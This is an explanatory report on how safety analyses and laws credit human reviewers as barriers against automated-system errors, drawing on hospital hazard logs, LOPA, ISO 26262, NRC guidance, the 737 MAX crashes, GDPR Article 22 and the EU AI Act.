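# Human Oversight as a Safety Barrier and the Moral Crumple Zone

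## What it means to count a person as a safety barrier

In human oversight, a person called a human reviewer checks an automated system's outputs, or watches the system work, and can overrule it. The reviewer may be a pharmacist, a caseworker, or a safety driver, whom a company employs to supervise an automated vehicle under test and take over when it errs. Engineers and regulators often count the reviewer as a protection against the system's mistakes, as they would an alarm or a guard rail. The reviewer can also become a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced this term for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it. Both roles were at issue in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat at the wheel.

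Suppose a hospital buys software that suggests drug doses based on the patient's age, weight and diagnosis in the electronic record. A pharmacist approves each dose before a nurse gives the drug.

### The pharmacist in the hazard log

A hazard is a way a system could cause harm. One hazard here is that the tool suggests an overdose. Suppose a child weighs 20 kilograms (44 pounds) and a clerk types 44 into a field meant for kilograms. The tool then suggests 2.2 times the right dose, which is enough to kill with some drugs.

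Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A mitigation is any measure that lowers either one. For example, an antidote on the ward makes an overdose less deadly, and a clear label on the weight field makes one less likely. A safety barrier is a narrower category: anything, technical or human, that people rely on to stop a fault from becoming harm. If a clerk enters a child's weight incorrectly, the pharmacist relied on to catch the error before it harms the child is a safety barrier.

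A hazard log is an organisation's up-to-date record of each way a system could cause harm, the measures against it, and the risk that analysts judge to remain. Such logs are routine in English health care, where two standards with legal backing cover clinical software, DCB0129 for the organisations that build it and DCB0160 for those that use it. DCB0160, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), remains active, though NHS England ran a consultation on improving both standards that closed on September 11, 2026. In its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England also tells hospitals to write a hazard log for AI software that listens to patient consultations and drafts the notes. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the companies that build the most advanced AI models are also in a good position to keep such logs, since they already publish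 test results and documents that outline each model's risks and the measures against them.

One row of the dose tool's log might look like the table below. Its ratings come from the risk matrix in the *UK Core Hazard Log*, a real log for a British health-data standard. The matrix combines five grades of likelihood with five of consequence to give a risk from 1 (acceptable) to 5 (unacceptable).

| Field | Entry |
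| --- | --- |
| Hazard | Tool suggests an overdose |
| Cause | Clerk enters weight in pounds where the field expects kilograms |
| Possible harm | Death of one patient |
| Existing controls | "kg" label beside the weight field |
| Initial risk | Consequence Major, likelihood High: rating 4 |
| Added control | Pharmacist reviews every dose |
| Remaining risk | Consequence Major, likelihood Very Low: rating 2 |
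| Evidence | Written review procedure; pharmacists' training records |
| Owner and status | Clinical safety officer; control in place |

A rating of 4 obliges the hospital to eliminate the hazard or bring it under control. A rating of 2 is acceptable where further reduction would cost more than it gains. One added line has therefore taken the tool from unusable to usable. The consequence stays at Major, because a check does nothing to make an overdose less lethal. The whole improvement lies in the likelihood, which falls three grades, from "very possible" to "negligible or nearly negligible". That fall is the credit: the amount of risk reduction an analysis attributes to a barrier. (Some analyses write credit as a number. Here it is a move down a table.)

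If the analyst had trusted the pharmacist a little less and written Low, the rating would have been 3, which the hospital could accept only if further risk reduction were impractical. The decision therefore depends on one judgement about how often a pharmacist overlooks a bad dose, and the row contains no figure for that. The evidence cell shows that the review takes place, but not how many bad doses it catches.

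Where the pharmacist appears in the row also matters. NHS England's template has columns headed "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls", and Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2025) found that organisations fill them in very differently. The standard does not define an existing control. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists already checked every prescription before the tool arrived. The hospital could list them as an existing control and rate the initial risk as 2 with them in place. Its log would then show no added credit for a human, although the hospital would be relying on the pharmacists just as much.

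### Barriers in series, and the ranking of measures

Hospitals can use more than one barrier. If the software also blocks any dose above a set limit, a dangerous dose has to get past both the limit and the pharmacist. Suppose the tool proposes 100 dangerous overdoses a year. If the limit and the pharmacist each miss one in ten, ten overdoses get past the limit and one reaches a patient. A barrier's miss rate is the share of the harmful errors reaching it that it fails to stop, and multiplying miss rates in this way can make several mediocre barriers look very strong.

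The multiplication is valid only if the barriers are independent, meaning that one barrier's failure does not make another's more likely. Suppose the ten doses that slip past the limit are the ones where the weight was entered in pounds instead of kilograms. The software calculates the limit from the recorded weight, so the error raises the limit along with the dose. The pharmacist sees 44 kilograms in the same record and finds that the dose fits. In a test on all 100 overdoses, the pharmacist might still catch 90, but the limit would have stopped those 90 anyway, so ten patients a year receive an overdose instead of one. The hazard in the log row above is of this kind, so its rating of Very Low seems too low.

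Elish recounts a related failure, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant had at least two of every safety system. A relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain out, and backup water could not get through because a worker had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed the position of those valves. The operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full, so they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining backup pumps. The earlier faults and the misleading tank made this mistake more likely, so an analyst could not have treated it as an independent failure.

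Safety specialists also rank measures by kind, usually preferring to remove the hazard if possible, add an automatic protection if not, and only then rely on procedures and people. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, the US public health agency's scheme for protecting workers, has five levels: elimination, substitution with something safer, engineering controls, administrative controls such as training and job rotation, and protective equipment. CDC considers the top three more effective because they work "without significant human interaction", whereas the bottom two need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. Medical-device developers use a shorter list under the international standard ISO 14971. One project's documentation, rapath's *Risk management (ISO 14971)*, lists safe design first, then guards, alarms and interlocks, then warnings and training.

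For the dose tool, removing the hazard would mean using scales that send the weight to the record in kilograms, so that nobody types it. An automatic protection would be software that rejects a weight implausible for the child's age. It would catch many of the errors that the dose limit misses, because it checks the recorded weight itself. The pharmacist's review belongs at the bottom of the list because it is a procedure that a person carries out.

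A hospital may well still start at the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. CDC notes that elimination and substitution work best at the design stage and can be the hardest measures to add to an existing process. A hospital that buys a finished tool cannot redesign it, but it can write a new procedure for its pharmacists within a week. The hospital then lists the pharmacist as a safety barrier in the log, although the tool's maker could remove the hazard most cheaply.

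There is still a decent argument for keeping the pharmacist, who may notice errors that the designers of an automatic limit did not foresee, such as a drug that makes no sense for this patient. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data protection watchdog for its own institutions, similarly argues that exceptional situations call for human judgement, but only if the operator has enough time to react and an interface that supports stepping in. The pharmacist can also add errors, by changing a correct dose or delaying an urgent one. The ISO procedure requires developers to ask whether each control creates new hazards, and both of these would deserve their own rows.

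### Approving, watching, and reviewing in aggregate

Having a pharmacist review every dose is only one of the arrangements called human oversight, and any credit it might deserve as a safety barrier does not apply to the others.

In the example so far, the pharmacist must approve each output with a signature before a dose reaches a patient, so if the pharmacist is busy or unsure, the dose waits. This safeguard weakens when the pharmacist starts signing out of habit.

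The hospital could instead let the tool send doses straight to the infusion pumps, while the pharmacist watches forty pumps on a screen and can stop any of them. If the pharmacist does nothing, the drug flows. To prevent harm, the pharmacist has to notice something unusual, decide that it is a problem, and stop the pump before too much has gone in. Time matters far more here than when the pharmacist has to sign for a dose before it is given. The safety driver in Tempe had this kind of job.

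A senior pharmacist could instead review all the tool's doses and the patients' results once a month. This would be too late to help a child who had an overdose on the third of the month, but it could reveal a fault that nobody would see in a single case. For example, doses for kidney patients might run 10% too high, even though each dose looks ordinary by itself.

The main distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the monthly review from the approver and the watcher. The approver and the watcher both provide "real-time oversight", which covers anyone who can halt, change or override a single output before it does harm. "Systemic oversight" addresses patterns across many cases by retraining or redesigning the system or changing how people use it. The paper also describes compliance oversight, as when a hospital officer uses patient reports to order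 retraining. One person can hold several of these roles. For example, a radiologist may correct the AI's report on one patient and also pass on the pattern of mistakes to the people who can fix it.

How much credit a person deserves as a barrier also depends on whether they approve actions or watch them, because an action waits if the approver misses it but goes ahead if the watcher does. A log entry that reads only "human oversight" omits these distinctions. For the overdose in the row above, the monthly review deserves almost no credit for protecting the first child, but perhaps a good deal for protecting later ones.

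### Two questions about the credit

Does the reviewer stop the errors credited to them? And who answers for the errors that get through?

There are known reasons to doubt that a person will catch a system's errors. People tend to monitor a system poorly when it rarely fails (automation complacency), and they tend to follow its advice instead of checking for themselves (automation bias). Often, no one has measured these effects in the particular workplace. A systematic review, *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, covered 11 studies of AI tools that advise clinicians. Four described measures to reduce risk, including human oversight. None reported how often the clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

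Welfare administration has a similar gap. A Dutch city uses Avola, a tool that applies the rules on benefit eligibility, and stresses in its public register of algorithms that a caseworker has the final say. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) list among the hazards that a caseworker approves a wrong recommendation and a citizen loses benefits as a result. They also read the city's internal assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights. They found no evidence of rights violations in it, but the city did not track error metrics. Asked about them, it answered that "it happens", but is "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Without a count of Avola's errors, nobody can work out what share of them the caseworkers catch.

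The approval rate alone does not show whether reviewers would catch errors. If a pharmacist approves 999 of 1,000 doses suggested by a tool without changes, the tool may be excellent or the review may be a formality. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn against confusing the two. They use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently, for example because of a lack of time, evidence or authority. One indicator they propose is the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers detect.

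Organisations sometimes decide in advance who will be held responsible. In *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England tells clinicians that they are "professionally responsible" for the information an AI scribe collects on their behalf. With the dose tool, investigators would probably assign responsibility based on the paperwork. If the child dies, they will find a pharmacist's approval on the dose. The clerk who typed 44, the firm that designed the weight field and the analyst who wrote "Very Low" are all at least one step further from the dose.

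Blaming the pharmacist might be fair if, for instance, the pharmacist had plenty of time and a correct weight on the chart but skipped the check. Elish is concerned with cases where the nearest operator takes the blame and the rest of the system is protected from it. The EDPS warns that adding a human doesn't guarantee better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. The conditions that make a reviewer a poor barrier also make blame less fair, because they reduce the reviewer's control. A pharmacist who has a few seconds per dose and sees the same wrong weight on the screen is unlikely to stop the overdose and has little power over the outcome.

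## How a safety analysis gives credit to a human response

The dose tool's hazard log credits the pharmacist with a three-grade drop in likelihood but gives no figure for how often pharmacists miss a bad dose. Chemical engineers include such a figure in layer of protection analysis (LOPA). An analyst takes one possible accident, estimates how often it would start, and multiplies that rate by the chance that each safety barrier fails to stop it. Process Improvement Institute's *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026) reports that several companies developed the method internally and published papers about it in 1997. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, a US engineering body, held a conference that October at which participants agreed that a book should describe the method.

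### Multiplying the failure probabilities

The whole calculation is one product:

rate of harm = rate of the initiating fault × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability that one barrier fails when it is needed, which engineers call the probability of failure on demand. For a human reviewer, it is the expected miss rate.

Suppose a pipeline fills a fuel tank, and a controller stops the flow at the right level. About once every ten years (0.1 times a year) the controller fails and the tank keeps filling. An alarm sounds, and an operator who hears it can close a valve. The operator fails one time in ten. If the fuel keeps rising, an automatic shut-off should stop the flow, but it fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

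The credit a company gives the operator determines what other protection it has to buy. Say the company tolerates one overflow in 10,000 years. Without barriers it would have one every ten years, so the barriers together must cut the rate by a factor of 1,000. If the operator supplies a factor of 10, the shut-off has to supply 100. With no credit for the operator, the shut-off has to supply all 1,000; with a credit of 100, it has to supply only 10. In practice, some companies allow no credit for alarms and others allow a factor of up to 100, according to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013).

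Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities is valid only if the barriers are independent of each other and of the fault that starts the accident. The dose limit and the pharmacist were not independent of each other. The probability that two barriers both fail is p₁ times the probability that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. This equals p₁p₂ only if the first barrier's failure does not change the second's probability of failing.

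Suppose the controller and the alarm both read the same gauge, and the gauge sticks at half full. The controller keeps the fuel flowing, and the alarm stays silent. The operator's chance of failing is now close to 1, so the overflow rate for this fault is 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, ten times the calculated figure. If the shut-off also reads this gauge, the tank overflows every time the gauge sticks.

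Under a rule in Purdue University course material, an analyst may not count equipment from a control loop as a barrier if that loop's failure starts the accident. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), a bulletin from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a petrol overfill in a unit that captures vapour at fuel terminals. The overfill protection depended on the ordinary control system, so it failed when that system did. Fuel escaped, creating a risk of fire and explosion.

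### What an operator must do to earn a factor of ten

Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* lists the tests that any barrier must pass before analysts credit it. The barrier must be independent, and it must be big enough, fast enough and strong enough to stop the accident. Staff must keep it in working order, and someone must have shown that it achieves the failure probability used in the calculation. The company must also document all this and audit it periodically. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), HSE's research arm, adds that a barrier must be complete, which it sums up as "detect – think – do". An alarm that nobody hears is incomplete because it only detects the problem.

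For an operator, Purdue University sets four further conditions:

- An alarm announces the problem. A reading on a display is not enough.
- Somebody is always present where the alarm sounds.
- The operator has a procedure for that alarm and training in it.
- About 20 minutes remain before the hazard develops.

The analyst may credit the operator only once per accident, and training does not count as a separate barrier. Three alarms that go to one person do not make three barriers, because an operator who has misread the situation may well misread all three.

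An operator who meets the conditions usually gets one "credit", meaning a failure probability of 0.1. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* presents a tool for checking whether even that much is justified, based on the time available to the operator and the time needed to decide and to take corrective action. The 0.1 has to cover the whole response, including the equipment, so if the alarm fails 1 time in 100 and the valve 2 times in 100, the person can fail only about 7 times in 100.

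Engineers disagree about whether a human response should receive credit. In *Human IPLs and HEP IPLs* (2026), the consultancy Process Improvement Institute calls human response potentially a "great safeguard" because an operator can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown, and it points out that instruments fail too. But the consultancy concedes in *LOPA and Human Factors* that human error rates are hard to estimate and to measure at a particular site, which is one reason some companies give no credit. The Health and Safety Laboratory points out that operators usually run the process as well as guard it, so the person whose slip starts an accident may be the person the analysis relies on to stop it.

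The consultancy is right that refusing to credit anyone would be too strict for some jobs. A trained operator with a loud alarm, one valve to close and 20 minutes to do it probably succeeds more than nine times in ten. But a pharmacist who approves doses has no alarm to signal when extra care is needed, and a wrong dose looks much like a right one on the screen. An analyst who assigns that pharmacist the customary 0.1 probability of failure is using the figure outside the conditions it depends on.

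An operator may not be dependable even with an alarm. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* treats nuisance alarms and "alarm floods", in which many alarms sound at once, as factors in how well the operator performs. When INERIS, the French institute for industrial risks, rates a human barrier, its assessors look at independence, feasibility and response time. They then judge separately how the person obtains the information and how they diagnose the problem, which makes a weak step harder to hide in a single overall number.

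### Drivers and reactor crews

Carmakers credit the driver. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, an analyst gives each hazard three grades: severity, from S0 to S3; exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, from E0 to E4; and controllability, from C0 to C3. Controllability covers the chance that the driver or another road user can avoid the harm:

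- C0: controllable in general.
- C1: at least 99% of people can usually avoid the harm.
- C2: at least 90% can.
- C3: fewer than 90% can.

The three grades together determine a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. Suppose a steering-assistance fault could turn a car towards oncoming traffic at highway speed. The severity is S3 and the exposure E4. If the analyst picks C3, the system has to meet level D. If the analyst assumes that more drivers could avoid harm, the required level drops to C for C2 or B for C1.

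The evidence behind a step can be weak. For C2, an annex to the standard accepts a test in which all 20 of 20 drivers succeed. If only 86% of all drivers could avoid the harm, 20 in a row would still succeed about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect result therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that at least about 86% of drivers would succeed, which is short of the 90% that C2 requires. To support C1 with the same confidence, a carmaker would need about 300 drivers without a failure. The people in these tests are also driving, so a company cannot simply reuse their results for a safety driver whose job is to watch.

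The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a more demanding method that compares two times. A reactor's digital protection system may contain several identical channels, and one software defect can disable them all. The plant's owner may propose that operators would then do the system's job by hand. NRC's *Manual Operator Actions in Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses* (2014) announced guidance for judging such proposals, as Appendix 18-A of NUREG-0800, the manual NRC staff use to review applications. NRC (2016) replaced the appendix with guidance on manual actions in general, attached to chapter 18 of the manual.

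The time available is how long the plant can wait for the action, according to an analysis of the plant. The time required is how long the crew needs. Suppose a fault leaves 35 minutes before the water level falls too low. The applicant breaks the response into parts: 1 minute to acknowledge the alarm, 4 to choose the procedure, 3 to check a valve and 2 to start a backup pump, 10 in total. The applicant then adds a margin for mistakes, and the NRC accepts a margin equal to the longest time the crew would need to recover from any single credible error. If that error is choosing the wrong procedure and recovery takes 8 minutes, the crew needs 18 of its 35 minutes. Before the margin is added, the gap between the time available and the time required is 25 minutes, so NRC staff would look more closely at this case than at one with a gap of 30 or more.

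So far the analysis is only on paper, and the NRC also expects a test. The plant's crews carry out the action in real time on a simulator that reproduces the plant. Their average time must be no longer than the estimated 10 minutes, and every crew's time plus the margin must fit within the 35 minutes available. A crew that took 28 minutes would act in time to save the reactor but would fail the test, because the 8-minute margin brings the total to 36. The early estimates should be checked by people who did not make them. Once the plant relies on the action, it has to keep monitoring whether operators can still do it.

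Under NRC (2008), an applicant who could not find a manual strategy that worked had to install automatic equipment, while the 2016 text tells the applicant only to consider it. Both are guidance, so an applicant may propose another method. Under NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), the displays and controls for the manual action should also be unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system. For example, the manual controls should connect downstream of the equipment that the defect could affect. The dose tool's pharmacist would not meet this standard, because the pharmacist reads the same wrong weight as the software.

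Medical standards are looser about how much credit to give. ISO 14971 ranks controls but sets no figure for any of them, and under DCB0129 the analyst can claim any reduction on the risk matrix that they can defend.

| Scheme | Credit for the person | Usual evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LOPA | Usually a factor of 10 | Validated failure probability, with documents and audits |
| ISO 26262 | One safety level per controllability class | Estimated share of drivers able to avoid harm, sometimes from tests |
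| NRC guidance | Accepted or not | Timed simulator runs by the plant's crews |
| ISO 14971 | No set amount; warnings and training rank last | Maker's check that the measure is in place and works |
| DCB0129 | Lower grade on a risk matrix | Analyst's reasons in the hazard log |

### One reviewer, then two

Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases a year and makes a harmful error in 0.5% of them, or 500 cases. If an analyst credits a human reviewer with catching 90% of these errors, the estimated number remaining is 50. If the reviewer actually catches only 50%, 250 errors remain, five times the estimate, but the paperwork for the analysis would look the same.

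Reviewers also overrule correct decisions. The system gets 99,500 cases right, and if the reviewer overrules 2% of these, that adds 1,990 errors.

| Arrangement | System errors left | New errors from overruling | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reviewer | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Reviewer catches 90% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Reviewer catches 50% | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Reviewer catches 90%, wrongly overrules 2% | 50 | 1,990 | 2,040 |

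If every error counts equally, the reviewer in the last row has quadrupled the errors. Wrongly overruling 0.45% of the correct outputs would cancel the benefit of the 450 catches. But the two kinds of error may not be equally bad. For example, a loan applicant whom the reviewer wrongly sends for another interview loses a few days. Suppose each wrong overruling does a tenth of the harm of a missed error. The total harm is then equivalent to 50 + 199 = 249 missed errors, compared with 500 without a reviewer, so the reviewer is worth having. The reviewer's benefit disappears when a wrong overruling does about 23% of the harm of a missed error. LOPA's formula leaves out the harm from wrong overrulings because it includes only the accidents that get through.

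Suppose we add a second reviewer who also catches 90% of errors when working alone, leaving wrong overrulings aside for now. If the two reviewers are independent, the second catches 45 of the 50 errors that the first missed, and 5 remain. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 25 remain, and an analyst who assumed independence will have predicted a tenfold reduction in missed errors when the actual reduction is twofold.

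This dependence is easy to overlook because each reviewer can score well individually. In a solo test, each misses 50 errors out of 500, just as in the independent case, but 25 of the 50 are the same errors, perhaps because both reviewers trust the same misleading field in the record. The organisation can't detect this overlap from two separate scores of 90%, so it has to compare which errors each person missed.

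The rule for combining the reviewers also matters. Suppose they are independent, and each wrongly overrules 2% of correct outputs. If either can overrule the system alone, only 5 system errors remain, but the reviewers add about 3,940 new ones. If both must agree to overrule it, the new errors fall to about 40, but 95 system errors remain because both reviewers must catch an error to correct it. If all errors count equally, the total is 135, far below the single reviewer's 2,040. Requiring agreement suits work where wrong overrulings do serious harm, but it is a poor choice where a single missed error can kill.

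### The 737 MAX and the pilot who would act at once

The safety analysis of Boeing's 737 MAX credited pilots with a response, and two crashes proved that credit wrong. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the stabilizer on the tail to push the nose back down. As first delivered, MCAS could act on a high reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again 5 seconds later.

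Aircraft makers classify failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that Boeing had classed unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. This class covers effects such as reduced control capability or a heavier crew workload.

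The rating depended on what the pilots would do. Boeing assumed that they would easily recognise the failure, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and follow the procedures they had memorised. It also assumed that the pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve the heavier forces on the control column, rather than act within a set number of seconds. This assumption came from Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, and Boeing used it for flight controls on all its models.

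In the hospital's log, credit for the pharmacist lowered the likelihood of an overdose but not its consequence, whereas Boeing's assumption about its pilots lowered the rated consequence. A rating of "major" already includes the assumption that the pilot will succeed, so there is no separate miss rate to question.

Boeing did test the assumption, with pilots in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the causes of the failure, such as a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. They therefore left out the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, had pilots repeat the simulator evaluation and kept the rating. (The NRC's method, by contrast, calls for simulator runs that include failed displays and a range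 of ways in which the digital system might fail.)

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than its right. As the plane lifted its nose for take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. The airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. After the crew briefly extended the flaps and retracted them again, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but the last few only in part.

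On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely. This is fair evidence for Boeing's position, since it means that pilots could stop MCAS. But that crew did not act immediately either. After several activations, the captain switched off power to the trim motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The pilots worked through three checklists and trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. Three flights are far too few to estimate a miss rate, but the crew's response did not match Boeing's assumptions on any of them.

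Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an expanded procedure for pilots. It described the symptoms of a bad sensor and told crews to switch off the trim motor and leave it off. This was a procedural fix, which ranks among the weaker safety measures. Boeing was still working on a software update when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The aircraft's left sensor had read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling to hold it level. According to the flight data, the trim motor apparently had power again about 32 seconds before impact. Five seconds after the pilots' last brief trim inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

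The pilots were not independent of the fault they had to stop, because the bad sensor that set off MCAS also caused the shaking column and the conflicting readings. The crews had to find the right procedure among several plausible ones when they most needed it. The stuck fuel gauge poses the same problem, except that it keeps the operator's alarm from sounding, while the sensor set off many alarms. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots' responses. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that these crews faced several alarms and alerts at once, whereas certification had assumed something different. He added that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

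The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to make Boeing reconsider every 737 MAX assessment that relied on pilots responding immediately and correctly, accounting for all the alerts that could accompany the failure. Where pilots might act differently, Boeing should change the design, the procedures or the training. The FAA should require the same of other makers of large aircraft and notify foreign regulators. It should also develop standards for cockpit systems that tell pilots which action comes first when several alerts sound together, and then require such systems.

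The NTSB's other recommendations concerned the method. A joint study by the FAA and industry found in 2002 that nobody had a way to evaluate the probability of human error when operating a particular design. In 2019 the NTSB thought better methods probably existed by then, but noted that certification still did not require them. It asked the FAA to develop tools for validating assumptions about how pilots respond, and to write their use into its regulations and guidance.

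## Laws and official rules that rely on a human reviewer

Boeing's safety analysis stated what pilots would do, so investigators could compare that assumption with what happened. Laws on automated decisions usually require a person somewhere in the process without stating how many errors that person should stop. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. These are 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten court rulings, manuals and policies about risk-scoring tools in US criminal justice and child welfare.

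### Three ways of requiring a person

Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Argentina, Kenya and South Africa have similar default bans, while Brazil allows such decisions but gives the people affected certain protections. Twelve of the texts explicitly let people ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

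Another 14 documents emphasize human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decision-making, for example, requires a person to make the final decision whenever a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high impact. This group also includes all ten documents on risk-scoring tools. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and stresses that supervisors have "full discretion" over the outcome.

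The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input. Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". None of the seven defines the word precisely, but Green found three recurring requirements. The reviewer must be able to overrule the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output.

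Even these strictest documents describe the reviewer's position but not their results. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that recent American rules have the same weakness. The White House's AI framework and new state laws both use human review as the default safeguard, and Spatola warns that policymakers may confuse "human presence with human judgment".

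### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

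Human involvement before a decision may therefore put that decision outside Article 22, while human review afterwards is part of the remedy.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, and this condition is open to abuse. Suppose a lender's software refuses 500 loan applications a day. If the refusals go out automatically, Article 22 applies. The lender then hires one employee to click "confirm" on each refusal, which leaves less than a minute per case in an eight-hour day. Under a literal reading, the decisions are no longer solely automated, so the applicants lose the protection of Article 22. They gain almost nothing in return, because the employee has too little time to look for errors.

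Regulators have tried to close this gap through guidance. EU data protection authorities wrote in 2018 that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office says that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. But in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human actually made a decision.

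In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to evade. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier interpret this to mean that Article 22 applies when the final decision rests decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise.

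So a loan officer's authority to depart from the score is not enough by itself. If nearly every low score leads to a refusal, the 500 daily clicks probably do not help the lender. To show this, an applicant would need to know how often the officers depart from the score, and that figure is in the lender's records.

In Britain, by contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and since February 2026 organisations have generally been allowed to automate significant decisions completely. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which writes the regulators' test into law. Because British lenders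 can lawfully automate their decisions, they have less reason to hire a token reviewer, but their customers have lost the default ban on full automation.

United States law also relies on a human reviewer for some medical software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some programs that advise clinicians are not medical devices, so the Food and Drug Administration does not regulate them as devices. The program must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation. The maker must not intend the clinician to rely primarily on the recommendation.

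The dose tool might qualify if it displayed the patient's weight, age and diagnosis along with its formula. The pharmacist could then repeat the calculation, but would get the same overdose if the weight had been entered in pounds. The exemption requires the manufacturer to make review possible, but nobody has to show that clinicians do the review or that it catches errors.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

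The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, goes further by regulating the reviewer's working conditions. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare, and AI that is either a safety component of certain regulated products or such a product itself. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops the system, from the deployer, who uses it.

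Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the reviewer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all;
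- stop the system safely, for example with a "stop" button.

The provider can build the necessary oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The two checks are not independent if both people look at the same blurred photograph. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum work if it considers the check disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest.

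Automation bias is the only cognitive bias named in Article 14, which Laux and Ruschemeier believe is the first provision of EU law to name one. They argue that a provider should have to check whether its oversight measures work, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. On their reading, a paragraph in the manual warning that users may over-rely on the system would not be enough. No court has ruled on this, since the duty does not yet apply.

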